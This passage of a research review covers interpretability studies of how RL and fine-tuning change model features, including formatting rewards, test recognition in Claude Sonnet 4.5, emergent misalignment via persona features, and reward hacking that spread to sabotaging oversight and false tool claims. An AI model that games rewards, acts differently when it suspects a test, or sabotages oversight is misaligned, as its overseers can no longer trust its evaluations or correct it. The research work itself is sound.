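Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If running right still hits the coin by accident in half of those levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses only 1% of the available reward, but over a long training run that was apparently enough to make the difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result. After training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent also collected coins elsewhere.

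The agent's reliance on location was harder to remove in a maze game, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When placed on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had helped during training, so a feature can gain too much influence even when it contributed to success.

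### Formatting features in a small language model

Rewards for language models can also combine several requirements. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each sampled response with others to the same prompt. A response earned the reward only if its final answer was correct and appeared inside a required wrapper. Training could therefore increase the influence of features that led the model to write the wrapper, as well as features that helped with the arithmetic.

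The researchers saved 13 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 600. Their method, *Fixed-SAE Track*, trains one SAE on activations pooled from all the checkpoints and then freezes it. Because the pool includes later checkpoints, the SAE's dictionary can contain features that formed during RL. The dictionary had 12,288 entries, of which 32 could be active at a time.

The substantial changes were mostly in about ten features at layer 27 of the 28-layer model. SAEs trained on earlier layers showed less change. The largest shift in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6, compared with 0.060 at layer 27. The features that grew responded mostly to arithmetic operators, mathematical typesetting, paragraph breaks, and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that shrank responded to people and objects in the problem, units, and connecting text.

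The measurements come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, while the labels come from tokens in the answers. A weaker feature for objects at the last prompt token does not show that the model represented the problem less well, because that information may remain at the tokens where the problem mentions the objects.

To separate formatting from mathematics, Du and colleagues graded each response in three ways. Strict accuracy was the share of responses with a correct answer in the wrapper, lenient accuracy was the share with a correct answer in any format, and the wrapper rate was the share that used the wrapper, whether or not the answer was correct. They then steered the starting model by adding the directions of the features that had grown.

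| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Wrapper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before RL, steering strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Before RL, steering strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Before RL, steering strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Before RL, steering strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering at strength 10 matched RL on all three measures, within the margin of error. Random directions did not produce the same peak. The proportions and their confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems, in which case strict accuracy would have risen from 6 correct answers to 23 with steering and 21 with RL. According to the abstract, steering recovered about 80% of RL's gain, but these figures put the share above 100%.

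Most of the gain in strict accuracy came from the model using the wrapper more often. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the wrapper rate, which gives 0.025 before RL and 0.164 after it. Multiplying the lenient accuracy before RL (0.275) by the wrapper rate after RL (0.533) would give 0.147. RL on one set of problems also increased use of the wrapper on another. Training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, raised strict accuracy on the harder MATH-500 by 0.13 but lenient accuracy by only 0.03.

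The steering result is good evidence that the starting model could already use these features to produce the wrapper. In this case, changing when the features fire was enough, without changing the readout. But layer 27 is so close to the output that there was little readout to test.

About 86% of the total growth in these features happened in the first 50 steps. Step 50 was the first checkpoint after the start, so the timing within that interval is unknown. The growth was partly reproducible across RL algorithms, with an average correlation of 0.42 between algorithms when features were ranked by how much they changed. GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, agreed more on which features to suppress than on which to amplify.

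In one heavily trained run, responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model learned to write only the wrapped answer, which kept the reward high. Du and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in an unintended way. In other settings, it can lead to much broader misbehaviour. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length on GSM8K and MATH-500. Whatever features drove the brevity, their effect depended on the prompts, and a test on held-out problems alone would have missed it.

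### Longer training and features for arithmetic

The original run appeared to plateau because its learning rate shrank over time. When Du and colleagues continued from there for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, up from 0.300 for the starting model. The wrapper rate rose much more, from 0.108 to 0.983. If this test also had 120 problems, the gain in lenient accuracy is 13 more correct answers, or about 1.8 standard errors assuming the two scores are independent. Reasoning therefore likely improved somewhat, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the change in format.

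They also looked for features involved in the arithmetic itself. These had to be active in the starting model's rare correct answers, respond more to hard mathematics than to trivial prompts, grow across several benchmarks and be prominent late in the answer. Ablating them from the RL model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500, while ablating a set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more than 0.008. Ablating the arithmetic features hardly affected scores on tests of general knowledge or logical deduction.

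This is direct evidence that the RL model depended on these features. To show that RL had strengthened the dependence, researchers would also need to measure the effect of the same ablation before RL. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives a drop of 0.30 on GSM8K. Ablations in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive, although formatting features grew in those models too.

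Artificially activating the arithmetic features in the starting model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RL. The features' activity faded during the starting model's answers but continued throughout the RL model's. Steering at a constant strength cannot reproduce that pattern, which may be why it worked for formatting but not for arithmetic.

### What one frozen dictionary can miss

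Even a dictionary trained on every checkpoint cannot show whether RL created a feature. The SAE left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could be in that part. A feature that occurs in only a few late responses may be too rare in the pooled data to get its own dictionary entry. An existing feature can also look new if its direction rotates and a different entry then represents it.

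Because the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest entries, an existing feature can look new. Suppose the weakest entry it keeps has a strength of 0.4. A feature that grows from 0.3 to 0.5 would then appear to grow from 0 to 0.5, although the model had it from the start. Different dictionaries also did not find exactly the same features. Among sparse SAE designs, the directions that grew most had an average best-match cosine similarity of about 0.30, well above the 0.05 expected by chance but far below the 1 of identical directions.

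Du and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark in which experimenters would know in advance which features are new, but report no results from it. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that early RL in this small model mostly made existing formatting features fire more strongly.

### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared RL with SFT in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL models trained with GRPO and received rewards only for correct final answers. The SFT models imitated full solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH500 and two question-answering tests outside mathematics.

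| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Shi and colleagues then trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each tuned model and its base. SFT produced many features with decoder norms almost exclusive to the tuned model, while most features remained shared after RL. A crosscoder trained jointly on all three models showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

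The contrast may not come from the training objective alone. SFT used a learning rate 50 times that of RL, and the SFT models learned from text written by another model. Either difference could produce larger changes. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues showed can make a feature look exclusive to one model when the other only represents it more weakly. Since SFT changed the model more, this error probably inflated its count of exclusive features more than RL's.

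To study timing, Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 features most specific to the tuned model at each one. Under SFT, many features stayed on the list from an early checkpoint onwards. Under RL, successive lists shared almost no features until near the end of training. They conclude that SFT quickly settles on a set of specialised features, while RL keeps reorganising them.

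This part of the evidence is weak. The paper describes no step for matching features between the separately trained crosscoders, and the same feature may have a different number in each. Even with perfect matching, a ranking is unstable when the scores are nearly tied. If most features have a ratio close to 0.5 after RL, random variation of 0.01 could change much of the top 50, whereas after SFT, features with ratios near 1 would stay on the list.

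### Features that seemed to carry over to other tasks

Shi and colleagues next asked why RL on mathematics helped with other subjects. From five question-answering tests, they selected the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model answered incorrectly. They kept the features that were more active in the RL model on those questions in all five tests, which left 50 features for the 4B model and 16 for the 7B model.

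Setting these features to zero in the RL models made the models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the test. Setting the features to a high value in the base models made those models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly. Similar interventions had effects in the same directions on two tests that were not used to choose the features.

The way the questions were selected makes these figures hard to interpret. The RL models had answered all of them correctly and the base models none, so any disturbance could only lower the RL models' score and raise the base models'. On a four-option question, a base model that switched from its wrong answer to a random choice among the other three would be right 33% of the time. The reported gains on OpenBookQA, which has four options, were 36 points for the 4B model and 12.5 for the 7B model. The 7B model's gain of 56 points on SciQ is more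 impressive, but the study reports no comparison with random features. Testing on all the questions, including those the base model had answered correctly, would show whether the intervention improves accuracy overall.

All the tests that supplied these features used multiple-choice questions, so the features they share may relate to selecting an option rather than to reasoning. Before RL, the 4B base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance level for questions with five options. Better handling of the answer format could explain part of the large improvement after RL.

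Both studies found that RL changed the model's features relatively little, and that strengthening some of the affected features in the starting model reproduced part of RL's benefit. Their findings differ on timing and on what those features do. Du and colleagues found rapid growth in formatting features near the output, while Shi and colleagues reported continuing change in the middle of the network and a set of features for general problem-solving. Both patterns could be real, because the studies used different layers, models and measures. The claim about formatting has better support, since Du and colleagues graded format and correctness separately.

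### Recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes a similar comparison in a much larger model, between an early post-training snapshot and the final model. Post-training combined several techniques, including RL from human and AI feedback, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on the others. They then measured which features became more active on different sets of prompts. One set consisted of *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. The ten features whose activity increased most on these prompts included one for fake or suspicious content and one for machine-generated text. Features for fictional content and for discussions of AI safety became more active on other tests of misbehaviour.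 Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

For the honeypots, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being in a test cannot explain the growth. The same lists contained features for document formatting and computer code. Researchers chose the four test-related features because they looked relevant, and the growth of these features alone does not show that they affected behaviour.

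To test that, Anthropic subtracted the direction of each feature from the model's activations at every token. It did the same with six other SAE features and four directions calculated from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Without intervention, the model said it was probably being tested in over 80% of 100 honeypots, and it never misbehaved. All 14 interventions reduced these remarks. Some also led the model to misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of cases. Subtracting ten random SAE features with the same length reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, which is evidence that the effect was not just general damage to the model.

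The interventions raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, but it stayed at zero in another set about financial crime. Even under the most effective intervention on the honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the good behaviour.

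The early snapshot misbehaved more often under the same kind of intervention, even though the four test-related features were less active in it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests. However, the intervention subtracted a fixed amount rather than each feature's actual strength. If a feature had a strength of 1 in the early snapshot and 3 in the final one, subtracting 2 would leave −1 and 1, so the final model could appear less dependent on the feature simply because it has more of it. Ablating the feature in both snapshots would avoid this problem.

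Anthropic also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without any intervention. It collected 1,000 responses from the early snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the four features distinguished good from bad behaviour slightly better than chance. They therefore explain only a small part of the natural variation in behaviour.

The meaning of the features is also uncertain. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes words such as "fraud" as well as "fake". Many honeypots involve actual wrongdoing, such as deleting evidence before an audit, so subtracting the feature could make the model less likely to notice the fraud, instead of less likely to notice the test. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might combine recognition of tests with something related to good behaviour, but considers this unlikely given the text that activates them.

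Later reports suggest that the effect differs between models. *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card* quotes the card's report that suppressing these representations increased deceptive behaviour more than it did in recent earlier models. In its June 2026 summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected behaviour only modestly. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a feature's effects can also change during post-training.

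### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. Du and colleagues cite studies in which RL mainly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, and others in which prolonged RL extended the range of problems a model could solve.

A model can gain a new ability without gaining a new feature, so evidence about features cannot settle this question by itself. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If RL strengthens existing features until each step succeeds 90% of the time, the model will solve the problem in 35% of attempts. A test with 64 attempts would then probably show a new ability, although the model uses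 the same features as before.

Du and colleagues looked for such cases in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 GSM8K problems that the model, always choosing the most probable next token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model before RL. It solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of the samples were correct. RL had made success on these problems more reliable, but they were too easy to show what RL can do with problems that the model almost never solves.

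Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K before RL from 0.396 to 0.748, nearly as high as the 0.760 that RL reached without examples. On MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy only from 0.360 to 0.452, while RL reached 0.614. The examples therefore produced most of RL's gain on the easier problems without changing the weights, but just over a third of its gain on the harder ones.

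The arithmetic features could help explain the remaining gain. RL may have taught the model to keep existing features active for longer, or it may have created new computations that control them. To find out which, researchers could give the starting model part of a solution written by the RL model and copy in the RL model's activations for the arithmetic features at each token. If the starting model then continued the solution correctly much more often than with the text alone, its later layers could already use those features, and RL would mainly have changed when they fire.

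## Why narrow training can change many behaviours at once

A single feature can influence several behaviours. For example, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction pushed chat models towards refusing a request, but also towards answering "Certainly" when a prompt asked whether the request could cause harm. If training on one task makes such a feature more active, the other behaviours that depend on it can change, even if no training example concerns them.

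Suppose a model has a feature for a reckless speaker. Each unit of it adds 1 to the score for writing insecure code and 2 to the score for recommending a crime. A developer trains the model on insecure code until the code score has risen by 1.5. Training could reach that point in at least two ways:

| What training changes | Insecure-code score on a coding request | Crime score on an unrelated question |
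|---|---|---|
| The reckless-speaker feature becomes more active on every prompt (0 → 1.5) | +1.5 | +3 |
| "This is a coding request" gains an effect on insecure code (0 → 1.5) | +1.5 | 0 |

Both solutions fit the training examples equally well, but only a more active reckless-speaker feature changes the answer to the unrelated question. Gradient descent somewhat tends to find that solution, because the activation update described earlier favours features that already affect the trained output. For the change to spread, the feature must also become more active outside coding prompts. That can happen if training links it to something all prompts share, such as the markers that open the assistant's turn.

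### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a set of 48 questions were. Rates from studies that use different questions are therefore hard to compare.

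Most of the broad effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. Supplying insecure code without a warning also suggests something about the speaker, and a model that represents kinds of speakers could learn from that.

### How OpenAI found a toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) began by widening the range of training data. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and on secure and insecure code.

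A response counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. On 44 test prompts, models trained on any of the incorrect datasets gave misaligned responses, while those trained on the correct datasets did not. For instance, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. RL had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. Because a reward carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that the broad behaviour may be easy to learn because the model already represents it.

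To find the features involved, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They applied it to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and averaged each feature's activation over the test prompts. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation grew most on average across nine misaligned models, and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They then adjusted the steering strengths so that at most 10% of responses became incoherent, and selected the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

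The most effective feature ranked tenth by growth. In pretraining text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a model's restrictions by giving it a character to play. The researchers named it the *toxic persona* feature. A *persona feature* represents a speaker with consistent traits. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire.

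Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Because the team chose the ten features for their steering effects, selection partly explains the size of those effects in the original model. Subtraction worked in models trained on different subjects, which is stronger evidence of a common cause. However, as in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team subtracted a fixed amount, which is not the same as ablation.

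Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning amplifies these personas because they reduce the loss by making the incorrect training answers more probable. In their own experiments, however, steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts without making answers less factually accurate, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy. Training on incorrect advice may therefore amplify several related features, some that produce the errors and others that contribute more to the malice.

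### Whether the feature rose before the behaviour

The OpenAI team also varied the share of incorrect answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was incorrect. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the answers were incorrect, although the misalignment score was still zero.

This shows that raising the feature takes less bad data than producing measurable misalignment. It does not show that the feature rises earlier in training, because each dose was used to train a separate model. The scoring may also explain some of the gap. If the probability of a malicious answer grows from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few thousand responses will probably still report 0%. Comparing the log-probabilities of fixed malicious and harmless answers at successive checkpoints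 of one run would better test whether the feature rises before the misalignment.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports no reproducible change in representations that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin. Gradient sizes and the similarity between weight updates sometimes shifted, but not reliably when the behaviour did. These measures could miss a change in a single persona feature. In the same experiments, misalignment and recovery depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, so a single training run could easily be misleading.

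Wang and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with insecure code, and it recovered quickly. After 35 steps on batches of four correct examples, 0.1% of its responses were misaligned when the examples were secure code, and 0.5% when they were correct health advice. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

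We would expect that difference if fine-tuning had changed both connections, as in the numerical example above. Training on correct health advice can make the reckless-speaker feature less active, but it should do little to weaken a separate connection between coding requests and insecure code. The speed of recovery doesn't establish this explanation, because it would also be consistent with the model's earlier safety training having been overridden but not erased.

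### Persona features in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and another on good answers from the same field. They compared the two copies so that features for medicine or law in general would cancel out.

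Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment. Among the rest, features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers selected about 30 features per model by reading their labels and used them to steer the aligned copies. About one in five of these features produced misalignment. The table compares the highest misalignment rate in any of the three subjects after fine-tuning with the highest rate from steering a single feature.

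| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | Steering one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the 200 that had grown most. The best rates for these features averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected ones. This is good evidence that steering does not cause misalignment just by disturbing the model. They report no such comparison for Gemma 3, where the 62% rate occurred.

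A feature's growth did not predict how strongly it could steer a model. Its ability to cause misalignment also did not predict whether subtracting it would restore good behaviour. Subtracting the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour across all three subjects. These features were therefore enough to misalign the aligned copies, but the models trained on harmful answers had other ways of producing misaligned behaviour.

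### From web pages to an assistant's answers

Vetter and colleagues next looked for the kind of pretraining text that might have produced these features. They ran one million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The highest-ranked documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' training data are not public, so these documents came from a different, open collection. The fact that a document activates a feature doesn't prove that it helped create the feature. Testing that would require pretraining models with and without such text.

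They then used the documents for fine-tuning. For one version, they cleaned up the human-written text and added a suitable user prompt. For another, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new instruction and response inspired by each document. With 1,000 examples, the human-written versions caused misalignment in at most 4.6% of responses, often with a lot of incoherence. The synthetic versions reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of responses incoherent. Synthetic pairs inspired by random documents reached only 4.0% in the same model, so the subject matter contributed to the effect.

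Synthetic pairs also transferred between models. After training on pairs derived from a Gemma 3 feature, up to 10.8% of Gemma 2's responses were misaligned. The pairs evidently do not need to match the exact features of the model trained on them.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining forms the persona and fine-tuning binds it to the assistant's role. Training on a villain's speech in a story encourages a model to represent villains, but does little to make it answer users as one. Training on an instruction followed by a manipulative answer does this much more directly. The chat markers alone cannot create this binding, because the human-written documents also appeared as the assistant's responses. Increasing the feature's activation may not be enough either. Fine-tuning on raw documents increased the intended feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases, but mainly taught the models to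 produce text that resembled web pages.

The failure of human-written text to cause misalignment is less clear than the rates suggest, because only coherent responses could count as misaligned. After training on 1,000 human-written documents at the higher learning rate, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 2.3% of the time, but 73.3% of its responses were incoherent. Among its coherent responses, 8.6% were misaligned, compared with 7.5% after training on synthetic pairs at the same learning rate. This comparison is rough because there were few coherent answers, but incoherence could have hidden some of the effect.

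Human-written answers can also cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. These examples were already answers to questions, which supports the idea that response structure matters. The effect of the upvoted answers suggests that harmful content is not the only cause.

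Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o. Five to ten training steps on human-written data, even harmless data, could make it incoherent and misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models. Both problems became less severe when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the training answers, often almost imperceptibly. Models can therefore become broadly misaligned without much activity in this feature, and training on text in an unfamiliar style may be one cause.

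### Amplifying a persona or losing earlier alignment

Zhang and colleagues describe a rival account in which narrow fine-tuning overwrites some of a model's earlier safety training. The model falls back on patterns from pretraining, and no persona needs to grow stronger. If so, the misaligned model should resemble the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues found only a modest resemblance. In the runs they tested, the two models' harmlessness scores on individual questions had an average correlation of about 0.3.

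The strongest evidence that losing safety training doesn't fully explain broad misalignment comes from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on the misalignment test, with failures confined to a few narrow areas. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. Safety training may still offer some protection, because RL that rewarded incorrect answers caused more misalignment in models without it.

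In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested both accounts in Qwen2.5-32B. They calculated an alignment direction by subtracting the base model's average activations from the instruction-tuned model's. They calculated a persona direction from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned responses. They then measured how fine-tuning on secure or insecure code moved the activations along each direction.

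They also compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. LoRA's *rank* limits how many independent directions each addition can use. The table shows the results for insecure code in the instruction-tuned model. The cosine is 1 if all of the change in activations follows the persona direction, 0 if none does, and negative if the change goes the opposite way.

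| Training method | Broadly misaligned responses | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

In all the instruction-tuned models, most of the change in activations pointed back towards the base model (cosines between −0.75 and −0.80 with the alignment direction). The cosines were similar for secure and insecure code and for both training methods, so movement towards the base model did not predict misalignment, while movement towards the persona did. Some of the movement towards the base model could reflect the training format instead of lost safety training, because the alignment direction includes everything that instruction tuning changed and all the training examples used a plain format without chat markers.

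Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning to capacity. In their account, LoRA has few directions available, so it uses an existing persona as an easy way to predict insecure code, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a separate solution for the coding task. Checkpoints from the full fine-tuning run support part of this account. Insecure code became more frequent early on, but broad misalignment did not exceed 0.75% at any checkpoint, so full fine-tuning did not first produce the broad behaviour and then suppress it.

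The reversal under full fine-tuning is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. It also occurred with secure code, at an average cosine of −0.065 compared with −0.073 for insecure code. Steering towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, but it lowered the loss on secure code about 70% as much, so most of the reduction had little to do with insecurity. Even the cosine of +0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the squared change in activations. The researchers also estimated the persona direction from models that LoRA had misaligned.

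Full fine-tuning can also cause broad misalignment. Training on bad medical advice instead of insecure code misaligned about 22% of Qwen2.5-32B's responses, and OpenAI's experiments misaligned GPT-4o with insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is closer than insecure code to broadly harmful behaviour in Qwen's representations, so learning it produces the broad effect directly. Their direct measure of this distance was only weakly informative, so this remains a hypothesis.

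Interventions give stronger evidence for amplification. Ablating the persona direction from the model trained on bad medical advice roughly halved its misalignment, from 21% to 10%, while ablating a random direction had almost no effect. Ablating the persona direction from the code experiment did not reduce misalignment. After correction for directions in which all activations vary strongly, the code and medical persona directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and those for other pairs of subjects were less similar. Different kinds of harmful data may therefore strengthen different personas that have a little in common.

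Nadaf looked for such a common part in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The resulting differences in activations overlapped far more across four subjects than random directions would. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its responses misaligned. These directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but the model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show that pretraining created them.

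Intervening during training gave mixed results. Removing Nadaf's directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment but also eliminated the narrow behaviour. Steering a 7B Qwen model away from Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction during training roughly doubled misalignment.

### Whether the model keeps personas distinct

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose a third account, in which harmful fine-tuning impairs a model's ability to play different characters by damaging the representations that distinguish one persona from another. They asked models to answer 30 questions about moral values as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered each question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

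Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme in all four model families. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. The stability measure fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning in general.

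Costa and Vicente recorded activations from Qwen3-235B for 1,000 character descriptions. They calculated the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions carry the variation between characters. Two directions with equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give 1.6. Moving every character by the same amount towards a toxic persona would not change the ratio. Training on insecure code lowered the final layer's ratio by 10.5% from the original model's, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two reductions was only half a percentage point.

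This is some evidence of a change that a uniform shift towards one persona would not explain. It is weaker evidence that the change causes misalignment, because the researchers did not test whether restoring the lost variation improved behaviour. The characters' average answers also moved further apart after training on insecure code. The models may have exaggerated the differences between characters while becoming less reliable at playing each one.

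Amplification has the best causal support of the three accounts, because steering and ablation change the behaviour directly, but the others could still contribute. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, strengthening the suppressed features for refusal or the assistant's identity sometimes restored alignment about as well as weakening the harmful ones. The same change may both strengthen a harmful persona and weaken the ordinary assistant.

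### Broad misbehaviour after reward hacking

Narrow training can also have wide effects if a model learns to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking in production RL could lead to emergent misalignment. This result is about behaviour, and is not enough on its own to identify a feature that connects cheating with the other misconduct.

Wang and colleagues studied a model in the o3-mini family that learned during RL to cheat on the tests for its code about 80% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of similar cheating. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but more specific tests showed that they had become more likely to claim results from tools they could not use and to sabotage oversight when it conflicted with their objective. GPT-4o also became more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended, but the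 o3-mini model did not.

The evidence about features comes only from GPT-4o. Its toxic persona feature was more active after training on cheating than in a comparison model, though less active than in broadly misaligned models. A new search for features found one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Adding either feature's direction to the original GPT-4o increased sabotage, invented facts and false claims about tools. Adding the toxic persona direction increased only the first two.

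These features are therefore sufficient to produce some of the same misbehaviour in GPT-4o. To show that they also cause it after reward hacking, researchers would need to ablate them in the models that learned to cheat. If the models then deceived and sabotaged less but still cheated on coding tests, the broader misbehaviour would depend on features that cheating does not require.

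## Tracing a binding to training data and testing it by retraining

Comparing checkpoints can show, for example, that a model began to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO, but not which preference pairs caused the change. *Data attribution* estimates which training examples caused a behaviour.

An attribution implies a prediction about how the model would have turned out with different data. To test it, researchers return to the checkpoint before the behaviour changed, remove or alter the suspected examples, and repeat the training with everything else the same. If the behaviour weakens more than it does when random examples are removed or altered in the same way, the suspected examples helped to cause it. Researchers can run this test on few models, because it requires the original data, training code and starting checkpoint.

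### Compliance triggered by a formatting instruction

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran such a test on OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. After SFT, the model refused harmful requests whether or not they ended with a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but sometimes complied with those that included the instruction. Goodfire, the interpretability company that employs Aranguri, gives an extreme example in its post on the same work, also titled *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The DPO model never complied when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit.

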